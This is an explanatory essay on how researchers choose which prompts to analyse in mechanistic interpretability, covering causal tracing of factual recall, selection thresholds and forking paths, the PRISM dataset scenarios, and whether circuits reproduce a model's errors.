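# Choosing which cases to analyse in mechanistic interpretability: researcher degrees of freedom and pre-registration

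## What does a researcher decide before looking inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training process, but training itself produces the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Researchers try to recover those steps from the network's internal numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this search for how a model solves a whole class of problems from an earlier line of work on large networks, which explained why a model made one particular decision.

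A researcher can't run a network on every input in a class, so they pick some and generalise from the results. The rules for choosing these inputs are the study's case selection. Researchers tend to describe them in only a sentence or two of the methods section, but they matter more than that suggests.

Much of the evidence comes from factual recall in language models, which are networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents such a fact as a triple of subject (the Space Needle), relation (its location) and object (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

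### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where in the network "Seattle" comes from. Their main model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters arranged in layers. At every layer, each token of the prompt has a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers. The layer adds an attention contribution to this vector, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP contribution, which a small feed-forward network computes for that token alone. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

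1. In the clean run the prompt goes in unaltered, and the researcher stores every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject at the input. The model has now lost much of the information that the prompt was about the Space Needle, and it will usually get the answer wrong.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its stored clean value. Everything after that point runs on as usual.

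If restoring that one state brings "Seattle" back, the state carried something the answer depended on. (Copying internal states between runs is known more generally as activation patching.) The measure is the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted, one state restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted})$$

One prompt gives a noisy picture, so researchers average over a set of prompts $S$:

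$$\text{AIE}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \text{IE}(x)$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. The MLP contributions at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They argued from this that MLPs in the middle layers hold factual associations.

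The choice of $S$ in the formula is easy to overlook, but it can lead two studies of the same model, using the same method, to different results even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake. In an invented example, a model recalls facts by two routes. For facts of type A, restoring layer 15 gives an indirect effect of 0.20 and restoring layer 30 gives 0.05. For type B, the figures are 0.02 and 0.14. If half the prompts are of each type, the averages are 0.11 at layer 15 and 0.095 at layer 30, and the study reports that recall peaks at layer 15. If 30% of the prompts are of type A, the averages are 0.074 and 0.113, and the study reports that recall peaks at layer 30.

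In the 2022 experiment, $S$ held only statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. This restriction is reasonable because the noise cannot remove more probability than the clean run gave the answer, so there is little effect to trace when the model gets a fact wrong. But the averages then describe only recall of facts the model gets right, and cannot show what happens with the others.

### One fact on its way into a study

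In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a language model that is built on Llama 2 and accepts both text and audio. One of their prompts is "The capital of Italy is". Researchers have to make about eight decisions before a prompt like that contributes to an average.

**Source dataset.** Modica and colleagues started from Known, the collection of almost 1,000 prompts from the GPT-2 XL work. Known contains only facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, so no later selection rule can add a fact that SpiritLM can recall but GPT-2 XL could not.

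**Wording.** "The capital of Italy is" and "Italy's seat of government is the city of" should both be completed with "Rome", but a model may get one right and the other wrong. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a study of which parameters encode which facts, used ten paraphrases for each combination of dataset and task and discarded the three on which the model did worst. This is a sensible way to remove clumsy templates, but it limits the analysis to recall under the phrasings that suit the model best.

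**Number of sampled answers.** A researcher can take the model's top-ranked token at each step (greedy decoding) or sample several answers at random. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold without expressing it, warns that the output can change with the decoding method and the phrasing, and that a model may generate a wrong answer even when it assigns a higher likelihood to a correct one. The number of samples also affects whether a case passes a rule such as "at least 80% correct". If a model gives the correct answer, "Rome", 70% of the time, independently at each draw, it passes with probability 0.53 when five answers are drawn (at least 4 correct) and 0.38 when ten are drawn (at least 8 correct).

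**What counts as correct.** Modica and colleagues accepted "Rome" and also close variants such as "Rome, Italy" or "the city of Rome". Meng and colleagues, when they collected their prompts, kept a text if the right object came before any other capitalised word. An exact-match rule would be stricter than either. Here is what three such rules make of five invented continuations of the Italian prompt:

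| Sampled continuation | Exact match | Rome comes before any other capitalised word | Names Rome and no other city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome | yes | yes | yes |
| Rome, Italy | no | yes | yes |
| the city of Rome | no | yes | yes |
| Italy's largest city, Rome | no | no | yes |
| a very old city | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **4 of 5** |

The **inclusion threshold** is the score a fact must reach for the researcher to analyse it. Facts that reach it count as "known" in that study. With a threshold of 4 out of 5, the capital of Italy counts as known to the model in the table under the third rule but not under the other two. Modica and colleagues describe their threshold in words, requiring that the model "readily generates" the answer.

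**Rule across modalities.** A study that compares two modalities (forms of input, such as text, speech or images) can require a correct answer in text only, require one in both, or build a separate list of cases for each. Modica and colleagues applied the same criteria to each modality and obtained two datasets. A similar choice arises among tasks within text. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tested facts through open questions, gap-filling, multiple choice, negated multiple choice and verification, and dropped any fact that fell below the threshold in any task. Under that rule, the Italian prompt could be dropped because the model answered "which of these is not the capital of Italy" incorrectly.

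**Exclusions.** Researchers find further reasons to exclude a fact as they work. For instance, to corrupt a spoken prompt, they must first find the stretch of audio in which the voice says "Italy", and it is fair to discard the recording if the alignment between words and audio is doubtful. It is also fair to exclude a fact because its subject is ambiguous or because the model splits its answer into several tokens.

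Tracing takes a lot of compute, so a researcher may cap the sample and analyse only some of the cases that met the selection criteria. The parameter study did so for this reason. It took the first facts in a random order that the researchers had fixed when they built the dataset, which left them little room to pick the cases they preferred.

Even a few choices allow many possible studies. The three scoring rules in the table, four thresholds (at least 2, 3, 4 or 5 correct out of 5) and three modality rules (correct in text, correct in both, separate lists) give 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible selections. If the same fact scores 0, 1 and 2 under the three scoring rules with spoken input, it enters the text analysis under 11 of the 36 selections and the speech analysis under 7. Two candidate wordings and two possible caps would bring the total to 144.

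These 144 possible studies are not independent. Every fact that passes at 4 out of 5 also passes at 3 out of 5, so the samples overlap heavily and their averages tend to move together. The count measures how much choice the researcher has, but finding the effect of that choice on the error rate takes a separate calculation.

### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists ran into this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions in collecting and analysing data that have more than one defensible answer, such as whether to exclude some observations or which conditions to compare. They looked through roughly 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists discard implausible reaction times. "Too fast" meant under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, depending on the article, and "too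 slow" meant anything from over 1,000 to over 5,000. None of these cut-offs was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one produced a result. A cut-off of four correct answers out of five is also one of several defensible choices.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI: the options for prompt, model, decoding, retries, parsing and metric multiply, and many of these choices have no principled default. The paper covers the behaviour of AI agents rather than their internals, but a researcher who begins an interpretability study by asking a model questions faces most of the same choices before patching any activations.

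The natural defence is "but I only ran one analysis". Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, wrote their paper to answer it. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the test, and $\phi$ the bundle of choices that goes into the test, rules for excluding data among them. They separate three procedures that people tend to run together:

- $T(y;\phi)$: the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
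- $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but different data would have led to different choices.
- $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is fishing.

The middle one is the situation they call forking paths, and it can arise without dishonesty. Imagine a researcher who traces a first batch of facts and sees that those with 3 correct answers out of 5 give messy results. She decides that a careful study should require 4. If the same facts had shown a clear peak in the middle layers, she would have kept them, reasoning just as defensibly that a larger sample is better. She computes one average and reports it truthfully, but its error rate is not that of a test fixed beforehand, because her choice of test depended on the data. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, discusses a study whose researchers may never have mined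 their data. His list of choices that could have depended on the data begins with the rules for including and excluding cases.

Researchers do revise filters after seeing results. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019) interviewed nine scientists about analyses they had published. One recalled a filter that "produced anomalous results", after which the team applied a stricter one. The nine were volunteers from fields such as human-computer interaction and proteomics, so the interviews show that the practice exists but are weak evidence of how common it is, especially in interpretability. Gelman and Loken note that having many possible analyses does little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Some patching effects may well meet these conditions.

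A confirmatory analysis tests a specific hypothesis according to a plan made in advance, while an exploratory analysis searches the data for something worth testing. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* holds that science needs both, and that the problem is researchers exploring first and then writing as if they had predicted what they found. According to *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, researchers can do this unintentionally, for example through hindsight bias, and it produces overconfidence in the result whether or not they intend it. Pre-registration, a time-stamped record of the plan, is meant to keep confirmatory and exploratory analyses separate.

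*Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) disputes the distinction. It describes a researcher who sees a result and then finds, in older literature, a hypothesis that fits it. The hypothesis is new to her but not to the field, so it is unclear whether her test is exploratory or confirmatory. Rubin argues that the hypothesis needs to rest on something other than the result, regardless of when she learned of it. Readers can judge whether it does from the stated reasons, the open data and checks under alternative analyses. The argument has force for hypotheses but seems weaker for thresholds, since hardly any theory of factual recall implies 4 out of 5 rather than 3. When the stated reason fits several numbers equally well, it is useful to know whether the researcher chose the number before or after seeing the traces. Rubin's other remedy, showing the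 result under every reasonable exclusion rule, also works for thresholds.

### A different question, or a wrong answer

A selection rule can affect a study in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

The selection rule can change the question a study answers. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state the estimand of every quantitative study, meaning the exact quantity it tries to estimate, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, which applies their advice to research on foreign aid, lists a quantity defined for each unit and a target population among the ingredients of an estimand. In causal tracing, the unit is a prompt, the quantity is the indirect effect of restoring a given state, and the population is the set of prompts that pass the selection rule. The average effect among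 facts the model gets right 5 times out of 5 and the average effect among facts it gets right at least 3 times out of 5 are therefore different estimands, and their correct values can differ.

Researchers are often right to narrow the question. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark for internal estimates that guide interventions on a model, requires a check that the unedited model succeeds at the base task before any comparison begins. A study with such a check answers a question about cases the model can handle, and it misleads only if its conclusion omits that qualification.

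A selection rule can also raise the chance of a false answer, depending on how the researcher chose it rather than how strict it is. Suppose one team commits to a threshold of 5 out of 5 before any tracing. Its question is narrow, but its tests keep their stated error rates. Another team decides between 4 and 5 out of 5 after looking at the traces. In its data, 200 facts pass the lower threshold and 190 pass the higher one, so the two questions are almost the same. The team keeps the version in which the effect is significant. This barely changes its estimand but gives it a second chance of getting a false positive.

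An attentive reader can spot the first problem by finding the threshold in the methods section, and can restrict the claim accordingly. The reader can't detect the second problem, because both teams could write "we analysed facts that the model answered correctly in 5 out of 5 samples".

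## Which facts count as known to the model, and does the rule change the mechanism found?

Meng and colleagues counted a fact as known to GPT-2 XL if the model produced the right object while writing ordinary text. They took the facts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records they built to test edits to a model's knowledge. For each fact, they gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence, let it continue greedily, and kept the text if it passed their capitalised-word rule. They used everything before the object as the prompt, which could therefore include text the model had written. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0% on the prompts they traced, so many facts counted as known even though the model gave the answer a fairly low probability.

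Meng and colleagues proposed that, as the network processes the last token of the subject, middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output memorised properties of it. In their account, attention in the higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. The traces looked similar in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. But for these models they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped any for which the larger model would have predicted another word, so the comparison included only facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete.

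All of this treats a correct answer as a sign of recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. The computation could be quite different in the two cases, even though the answer is correct in both.

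### Correct answers that may not be recall

Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They looked for shortcuts with three filters:

- **Lexical overlap:** the predicted word matches part of the subject's name.
- **Name bias:** the prediction is among the model's top 10 answers when the prompt says only that the name is common in a certain city or country.
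- **Prompt bias:** the prediction is still among the top 10 when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject.

They also estimated whether the model had memorised each fact, using the subject's Wikipedia page views for 2019 as a measure of popularity. They judged memorisation unlikely when the popularity score was below 1,000.

The filters flagged 510 prompts: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. Another way to cut the same set is by popularity, where 365 prompts fell below the line. Crossing the two gives this:

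| | Flagged by a filter | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Popularity above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| **Total** | **510** | **671** | **1,181** |

(The popularity breakdown leaves out 28 of the 1,209 prompts.) Only 478 prompts, about 40%, look like recall on both counts.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because a filter detects only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could check, and a model that does know where Lindgren was born would presumably also connect her name with Sweden. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that the filters also miss some shortcuts. They find it somewhat reassuring that the filters flagged about half of the unpopular facts, but the filters also flagged 41% of the popular ones, so the two signals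 are only weakly related in this sample. Perhaps each catches something the other misses, or perhaps one of them doesn't measure much. CounterFact also has only one prompt per fact here, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't check for lucky guesses, and some of the 478 may be guesses.

The inspection also revealed stranger cases, which arise because the model writes part of the prompt. One prompt already says that someone plays "the sport of ice", and the model supplies "hockey". Eight others contain the word "not", so "medicine" counts as the correct completion of a sentence about what a medical association's field is *not*. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer, so causal tracing had nothing to restore. These cases are too few to change an average much, but they show how little the capitalised-word rule checks.

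### How PRISM sorts predictions

Saynova and colleagues then built PRISM, a recipe for constructing a dataset for one particular model, with three criteria:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt states a subject and a relation, and the prediction has the right type, for example a place after "was born in".
2. **Confidence.** The prediction is among the model's top 3 for at least 5 paraphrases of the same query.
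3. **No heuristics.** The prediction rests on the fact in the query rather than on surface cues. The three filters and the popularity score stand in for this, since nobody can observe it directly.

The criteria define four scenarios. The counts are for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Source of the prompts | What the prediction must satisfy | Prompts (facts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences | The original next word is not a name or number | 1,000 (none) |
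| Guesswork | Real subjects, popularity below 1,000 | In the top 3 for only one paraphrase | 3,282 (3,181) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, such as "Serok Nuvrome" | In the top 3 for at least 5 paraphrases, with one kind of bias | 8,352 (1,868) |
| Exact fact recall | Real subjects, popularity above 1,000 | In the top 3 for at least 5 paraphrases, no bias, correct | 1,322 (191) |

PRISM's rule for exact recall is mostly stricter than the 2022 rule, but it is looser in accepting a correct answer that the model ranks second or third. The guesswork scenario doesn't require a correct answer. It includes the prediction that the record label Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia, when the right answer is Berlin.

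### What the traces look like in each scenario

An ordinary average of indirect effects gives more weight to prompts with high probabilities. Suppose noise lowers one answer from 0.60 to 0.10 and another from 0.06 to 0.01, and restoring a state brings back half of the loss in both. The indirect effects are 0.25 and 0.025, so the first prompt counts ten times as much. To avoid this, Saynova and colleagues divided each effect by the probability that the noise had removed:

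$$\text{NIE} = \frac{P(\text{restored}) - P(\text{corrupted})}{|P(\text{clean}) - P(\text{corrupted})|}$$

Both prompts now score 0.5. (They capped the values at −1 and 1, because the ratio can explode when the denominator is tiny.)

They traced 1,000 prompts per scenario. Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the mid-layer MLPs at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues had described. For generic language modelling and guesswork, the decisive states were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics recall, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than in generic language modelling. The results for Llama 2 7B and 13B were essentially the same.

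They then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses, and the mid-layer peak returned. Anyone who saw only that plot would conclude that mid-layer MLPs are decisive for factual completion, but two-thirds of the prompts don't show this when traced separately. Without normalisation, the exact-recall prompts dominated the average even more.

Information-flow analysis, a method from Geva and colleagues (2023), also separated the scenarios. In one part of it, the researcher stops the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls:

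| Prompts | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to other early-layer positions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct CounterFact answers (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 45% |
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

The earlier figure for the subject lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that it averages over the two.

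Blocking the subject had little effect on heuristics recall on average. It clearly raised the probability of predictions that rested on prompt bias and slightly lowered it for those that rested on name bias, so a scenario meant to isolate one behaviour mixed two. The case for late MLPs in heuristics recall comes mainly from the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state as if it were the model's final one. Saynova and colleagues used it to find that MLPs at the last token seem to produce the answer. Their abstract groups guesswork and heuristics together as cases where late MLPs matter, but the tracing evidence for this is stronger for guesswork.

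The rule for what counts as "known" can clearly change the mechanism found, since different prompts gave different peaks in the same network. It is less certain whether it did so in 2022, because PRISM's scenarios differ in more than the presence of recall. The heuristics prompts are about people and places that don't exist, while the suspicious CounterFact prompts are about real ones and have correct answers. The direct test would be to trace the 510 flagged CounterFact prompts and the 478 unflagged popular ones separately. Saynova and colleagues counted the two groups but didn't report separate traces, and they say that reproducing the old result with a mixture doesn't prove that the old result came from a mixture. Their results strengthen the mid-layer account if the estimand is narrowed to facts the model has probably memorised.

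### The thresholds that PRISM introduces

PRISM replaces one selection rule with several. Saynova and colleagues set the confidence thresholds (top 3, at least 5 paraphrases) by manual inspection, to get enough confident and unconfident examples. They believe that varying the thresholds slightly would not substantially change which examples are selected, but they don't test this in any appendix. They also don't say whether it would change what the traces of those examples show.

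The paper lists only five wordings for place of birth, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would remove every birthplace fact. That would eliminate one of the seven relations in the dataset.

Country of origin, by contrast, has sixteen wordings, so requiring 5 correct is a much weaker test. If a fact's answer has a 50% chance of making the top 3 for each wording, independently, it passes 3% of the time as a birthplace fact (5 out of 5) and 96% of the time as a country-of-origin fact (at least 5 out of 16). With a threshold of 4, it passes 19% and 99% of the time. Real paraphrases are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. But lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 could still let in several times as many borderline birthplace facts while hardly changing the number of country-of-origin facts.

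Saynova and colleagues varied a different choice, the prediction probability of the prompts they traced. Their main plots use the prompts with the highest probabilities in each scenario. When they traced those with the lowest probabilities instead, the last token of the prompt had larger effects. They list this sensitivity among their limitations, and suggest that either their measure of confidence needs work or models behave differently when probabilities are low. If the second explanation is right, requiring a minimum probability for inclusion can also move the peak.

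### Seven prompts about one fact

The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL concern 191 facts, an average of about seven prompts per fact. The confidence rule produces this repetition because it admits a fact only if at least five wordings succeed, and then includes every successful wording. "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" and "Shibuya-kei was created in" test the same association, and the model's internal states will probably be similar for both. The second prompt adds some information about how wording affects recall, but much less about how the model recalls facts in general.

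Survey statisticians have a standard way to work out the cost. Let there be $n$ prompts, $m$ per fact, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects of two prompts about the same fact. The variance of the sum contains $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

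The bracket is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. With $n = 1{,}322$ and $m = 6.92$, it works out as follows:

| Correlation within a fact | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Widening of the confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,322 | none |
| 0.2 | 605 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 334 | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 230 | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 191 | 2.6 times |

These figures assume the same number of prompts for every fact, and uneven numbers generally make the problem worse. Saynova and colleagues don't report the correlation. Their plots show 95% confidence intervals, but they describe no adjustment for repeated facts. The guesswork prompts hardly need an adjustment because they average only 1.03 per fact, so intervals that look equally reliable across scenarios may not be.

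A clear peak may well still be visible with an interval twice as wide. But repetition also gives more weight in the average to relations with more templates, and more data won't fix that. A country-of-origin fact can enter up to sixteen times, and a birthplace fact only five. Averaging within each fact first would remove this imbalance.

A similar worry applies to a classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained to identify the scenario from a prompt's tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. They held out a quarter of the prompts for testing but don't mention keeping all prompts about one fact on the same side of the split. The 1,000 exact-recall prompts came from at most 191 facts, so a random split would put nearly every tested fact in the training data under another wording. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from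 recognising facts rather than scenarios.

### Newer models

Later tracing studies have mostly tested whether the mid-layer account holds in other architectures, and have still counted a fact as known if the model completes it correctly. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly completed CounterFact sentences. Early MLPs stood out in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention had large effects in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

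Other experiments by Choe and colleagues make the Qwen result harder to interpret. In one, they restored a state but held selected modules at their corrupted values. In the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the most concentrated effects, this cut the restoration effect by 84% when they held the MLPs and by only 8% when they held attention. They argue that this experiment understates the role of attention, because information can route around a blocked attention layer. When they zeroed out attention in five consecutive layers, the model's output contained far fewer words related to the subject. Their explanation is plausible, but the first experiment's result also fits a simpler one, that MLPs matter a lot in Qwen as well.

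Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. In all four, they found the main early site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in the diffusion model derived from it. Both teams therefore found that attention contributes in Qwen, but they disagree about whether it is the main contributor. They used different samples and different measures (Park and Jo normalised their effects, Choe and colleagues didn't), and it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement these differences explain.

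Park and Jo also took the useful precaution of comparing facts with similar clean-run probabilities. The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models, but this could have been due to lower probabilities rather than a different mechanism, since localisation tends to be sharper for high-confidence facts. After matching, the peaks were still weaker in every group. However, matching on probability doesn't separate recall from shortcuts. Neither Park and Jo nor Choe and colleagues sorted the correct answers as PRISM does, so it remains unclear whether PRISM's result would hold in these models.

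*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) shows why the sorting still matters. It traces CounterFact facts in models that send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and it includes a fact only if the answer is a single token and the clean and noisy runs differ by a sufficient margin. The margin should remove many prompts whose answer can be guessed without the subject. But the paper's example prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with the answer "Virginia". PRISM's lexical-overlap filter would exclude this prompt because the answer is the first word of the subject. The margin can still admit it because noise on the subject also hides that word.

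Two other papers from 2026 question the link between a correct answer and a stored fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly. A rule based on a single prompt would exclude such a fact even though the model has it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes models inferring a correct answer from related facts without having encoded the fact itself. A rule based on correctness would count that fact as known. The same paper distinguishes between getting at least one correct answer across several samples and answering correctly consistently. Letting a model reason first might move it from 0 correct answers in 8 to 2 in 8, which passes an "at least once" rule but is little evidence of reliable recall.

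Wrong answers can also resemble recall in the model's internal processing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual queries. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 depended strongly on the subject of the query, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. Information flowed through the network in nearly the same way for these errors as for the correct answers, but the flow was much weaker for the other 7,381 errors.

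Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention from the subject and measuring how far the output distribution shifted. They counted an error as subject-driven if the shift exceeded the average for correct answers. This makes some of the similarity between subject-driven errors and correct answers circular, as they acknowledge for the attention results, though interventions on the subject's own states and on the last token gave the same pattern. They didn't apply the cut-off to the correct answers. Because the cut-off is the average for that group, some correct answers almost certainly fall below it and would have been classed as weak-flow had they been wrong.

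Popularity didn't separate the groups either. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct and 14% were subject-driven errors, compared with 5% and 1% among the least popular. PRISM would exclude these errors because it also requires a correct answer, but a high popularity score seems to indicate that the model has strong associations with a subject, not that it has memorised the particular fact. Researchers who analyse only correct answers can't see that the mechanism they call factual recall also produces errors. Circuit studies that leave out the inputs a model gets wrong have the same limitation.

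## What is missed when a circuit is judged mainly on inputs the model gets right?

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. They test its faithfulness, meaning how well the behaviour survives when they replace the outputs of everything else in the network. The result depends on which prompts they use, and prompts that the model gets right can dominate a test in two ways.

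*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. The part that searches for internal variables leaves out every example where the model gave a wrong answer to the original prompt or to an altered version used in the experiment. Gemma 2 2B answered 79% of the test questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, but only 55% once the order and the letters of the options had changed, so at most 55% of these pairs can be kept.

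The other way needs no filter, because the researcher picks a task that the model almost never fails.

### Indirect object identification

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model scored the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts with varying names, places and objects.

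The circuit has 26 attention heads (the units of an attention layer, which move information between tokens). Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also contains Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the correct name's score.

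Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts from the same template that had three different names, so that no name was repeated. They measured the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's score. By their definition, a faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. If the model wrongly scores "John" higher and the circuit scores "Mary" higher, the circuit's average is higher than if it had reproduced the error.

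The 0.7% error rate also depends on comparing only the two names. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was right on IOI 71% of the time when it could generate any word, and 100% of the time when they looked only at which name scored higher. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 92% and 100%. A continuation such as "the" counts as an error only when the model can generate any word.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small generate freely on 300 IOI prompts, and it failed 61 of them. It failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. If a researcher kept only the correct answers, the keys prompts would fall from 15% of the sample to 1.3% (3 of 239), and the remaining data would give little sign that the object matters. This is a small preprint, though the effect held across five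 random seeds. The paper doesn't explain the failures. An internal feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was about 56 times as active on failed prompts, but accuracy on the keys prompts didn't recover when they removed it.

### Agreement on correct inputs and on errors

If a circuit explains what a model does, it should presumably make the model's mistakes too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this directly. For each prompt they fixed a set of candidate answers and took the highest-scoring one as the choice, for the full model and for the circuit. They then computed two rates:

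$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{circuit's choice} = \text{model's choice} \mid \text{model correct})$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{circuit's choice} = \text{model's choice} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

The circuit has to match the model, not the answer key. On an error it must give the same wrong answer, so a circuit that "corrects" the model counts as disagreeing with it. (IOI has only two candidates, so there is only one way to be wrong. In a four-option question the circuit can also pick a different wrong option.)

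Zhang and colleagues applied this to IOI, to six combinations of model and task from MIB, and to a task called docstring, in which a four-layer model supplies the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. They left out a well-known task about comparing years because earlier work had found no errors on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-built IOI circuit and three automated methods. ACDC removes connections as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. They set all three to match the model's full output distribution rather than the right answer, so the objective gave some weight to preserving mistakes. Besides mean ablation, they tried replacing activations outside the circuit with values from another prompt (resample ablation) or with learned constants (optimal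 ablation).

These are the results for IOI under mean ablation:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | about 99% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | about 98% | 11.4% |

Faithfulness here is 0 for a fully ablated network and 1 for a circuit whose average logit difference equals the model's. (Wang and colleagues didn't normalise this way, so their 87% isn't comparable with the 0.956.) A value above 1 means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the model does. Edge Pruning has the highest value in the table and reproduces the fewest errors, which makes sense if its circuit leaves out whatever pulls the model towards the wrong name.

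### How the errors disappear in an average

Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate. Overall agreement is then

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{ok}} + \varepsilon\,A_{\text{err}}$$

Zhang and colleagues found 884 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ is about 0.009. The hand-built circuit's overall score is therefore 0.991 × 99.5% + 0.009 × 15.2% ≈ 98.7%. If it reproduced none of the errors, it would score 98.6%, and if it reproduced all of them, it would score 99.5%. How well the circuit reproduces the model's errors can therefore change its overall score by at most 0.9 percentage points.

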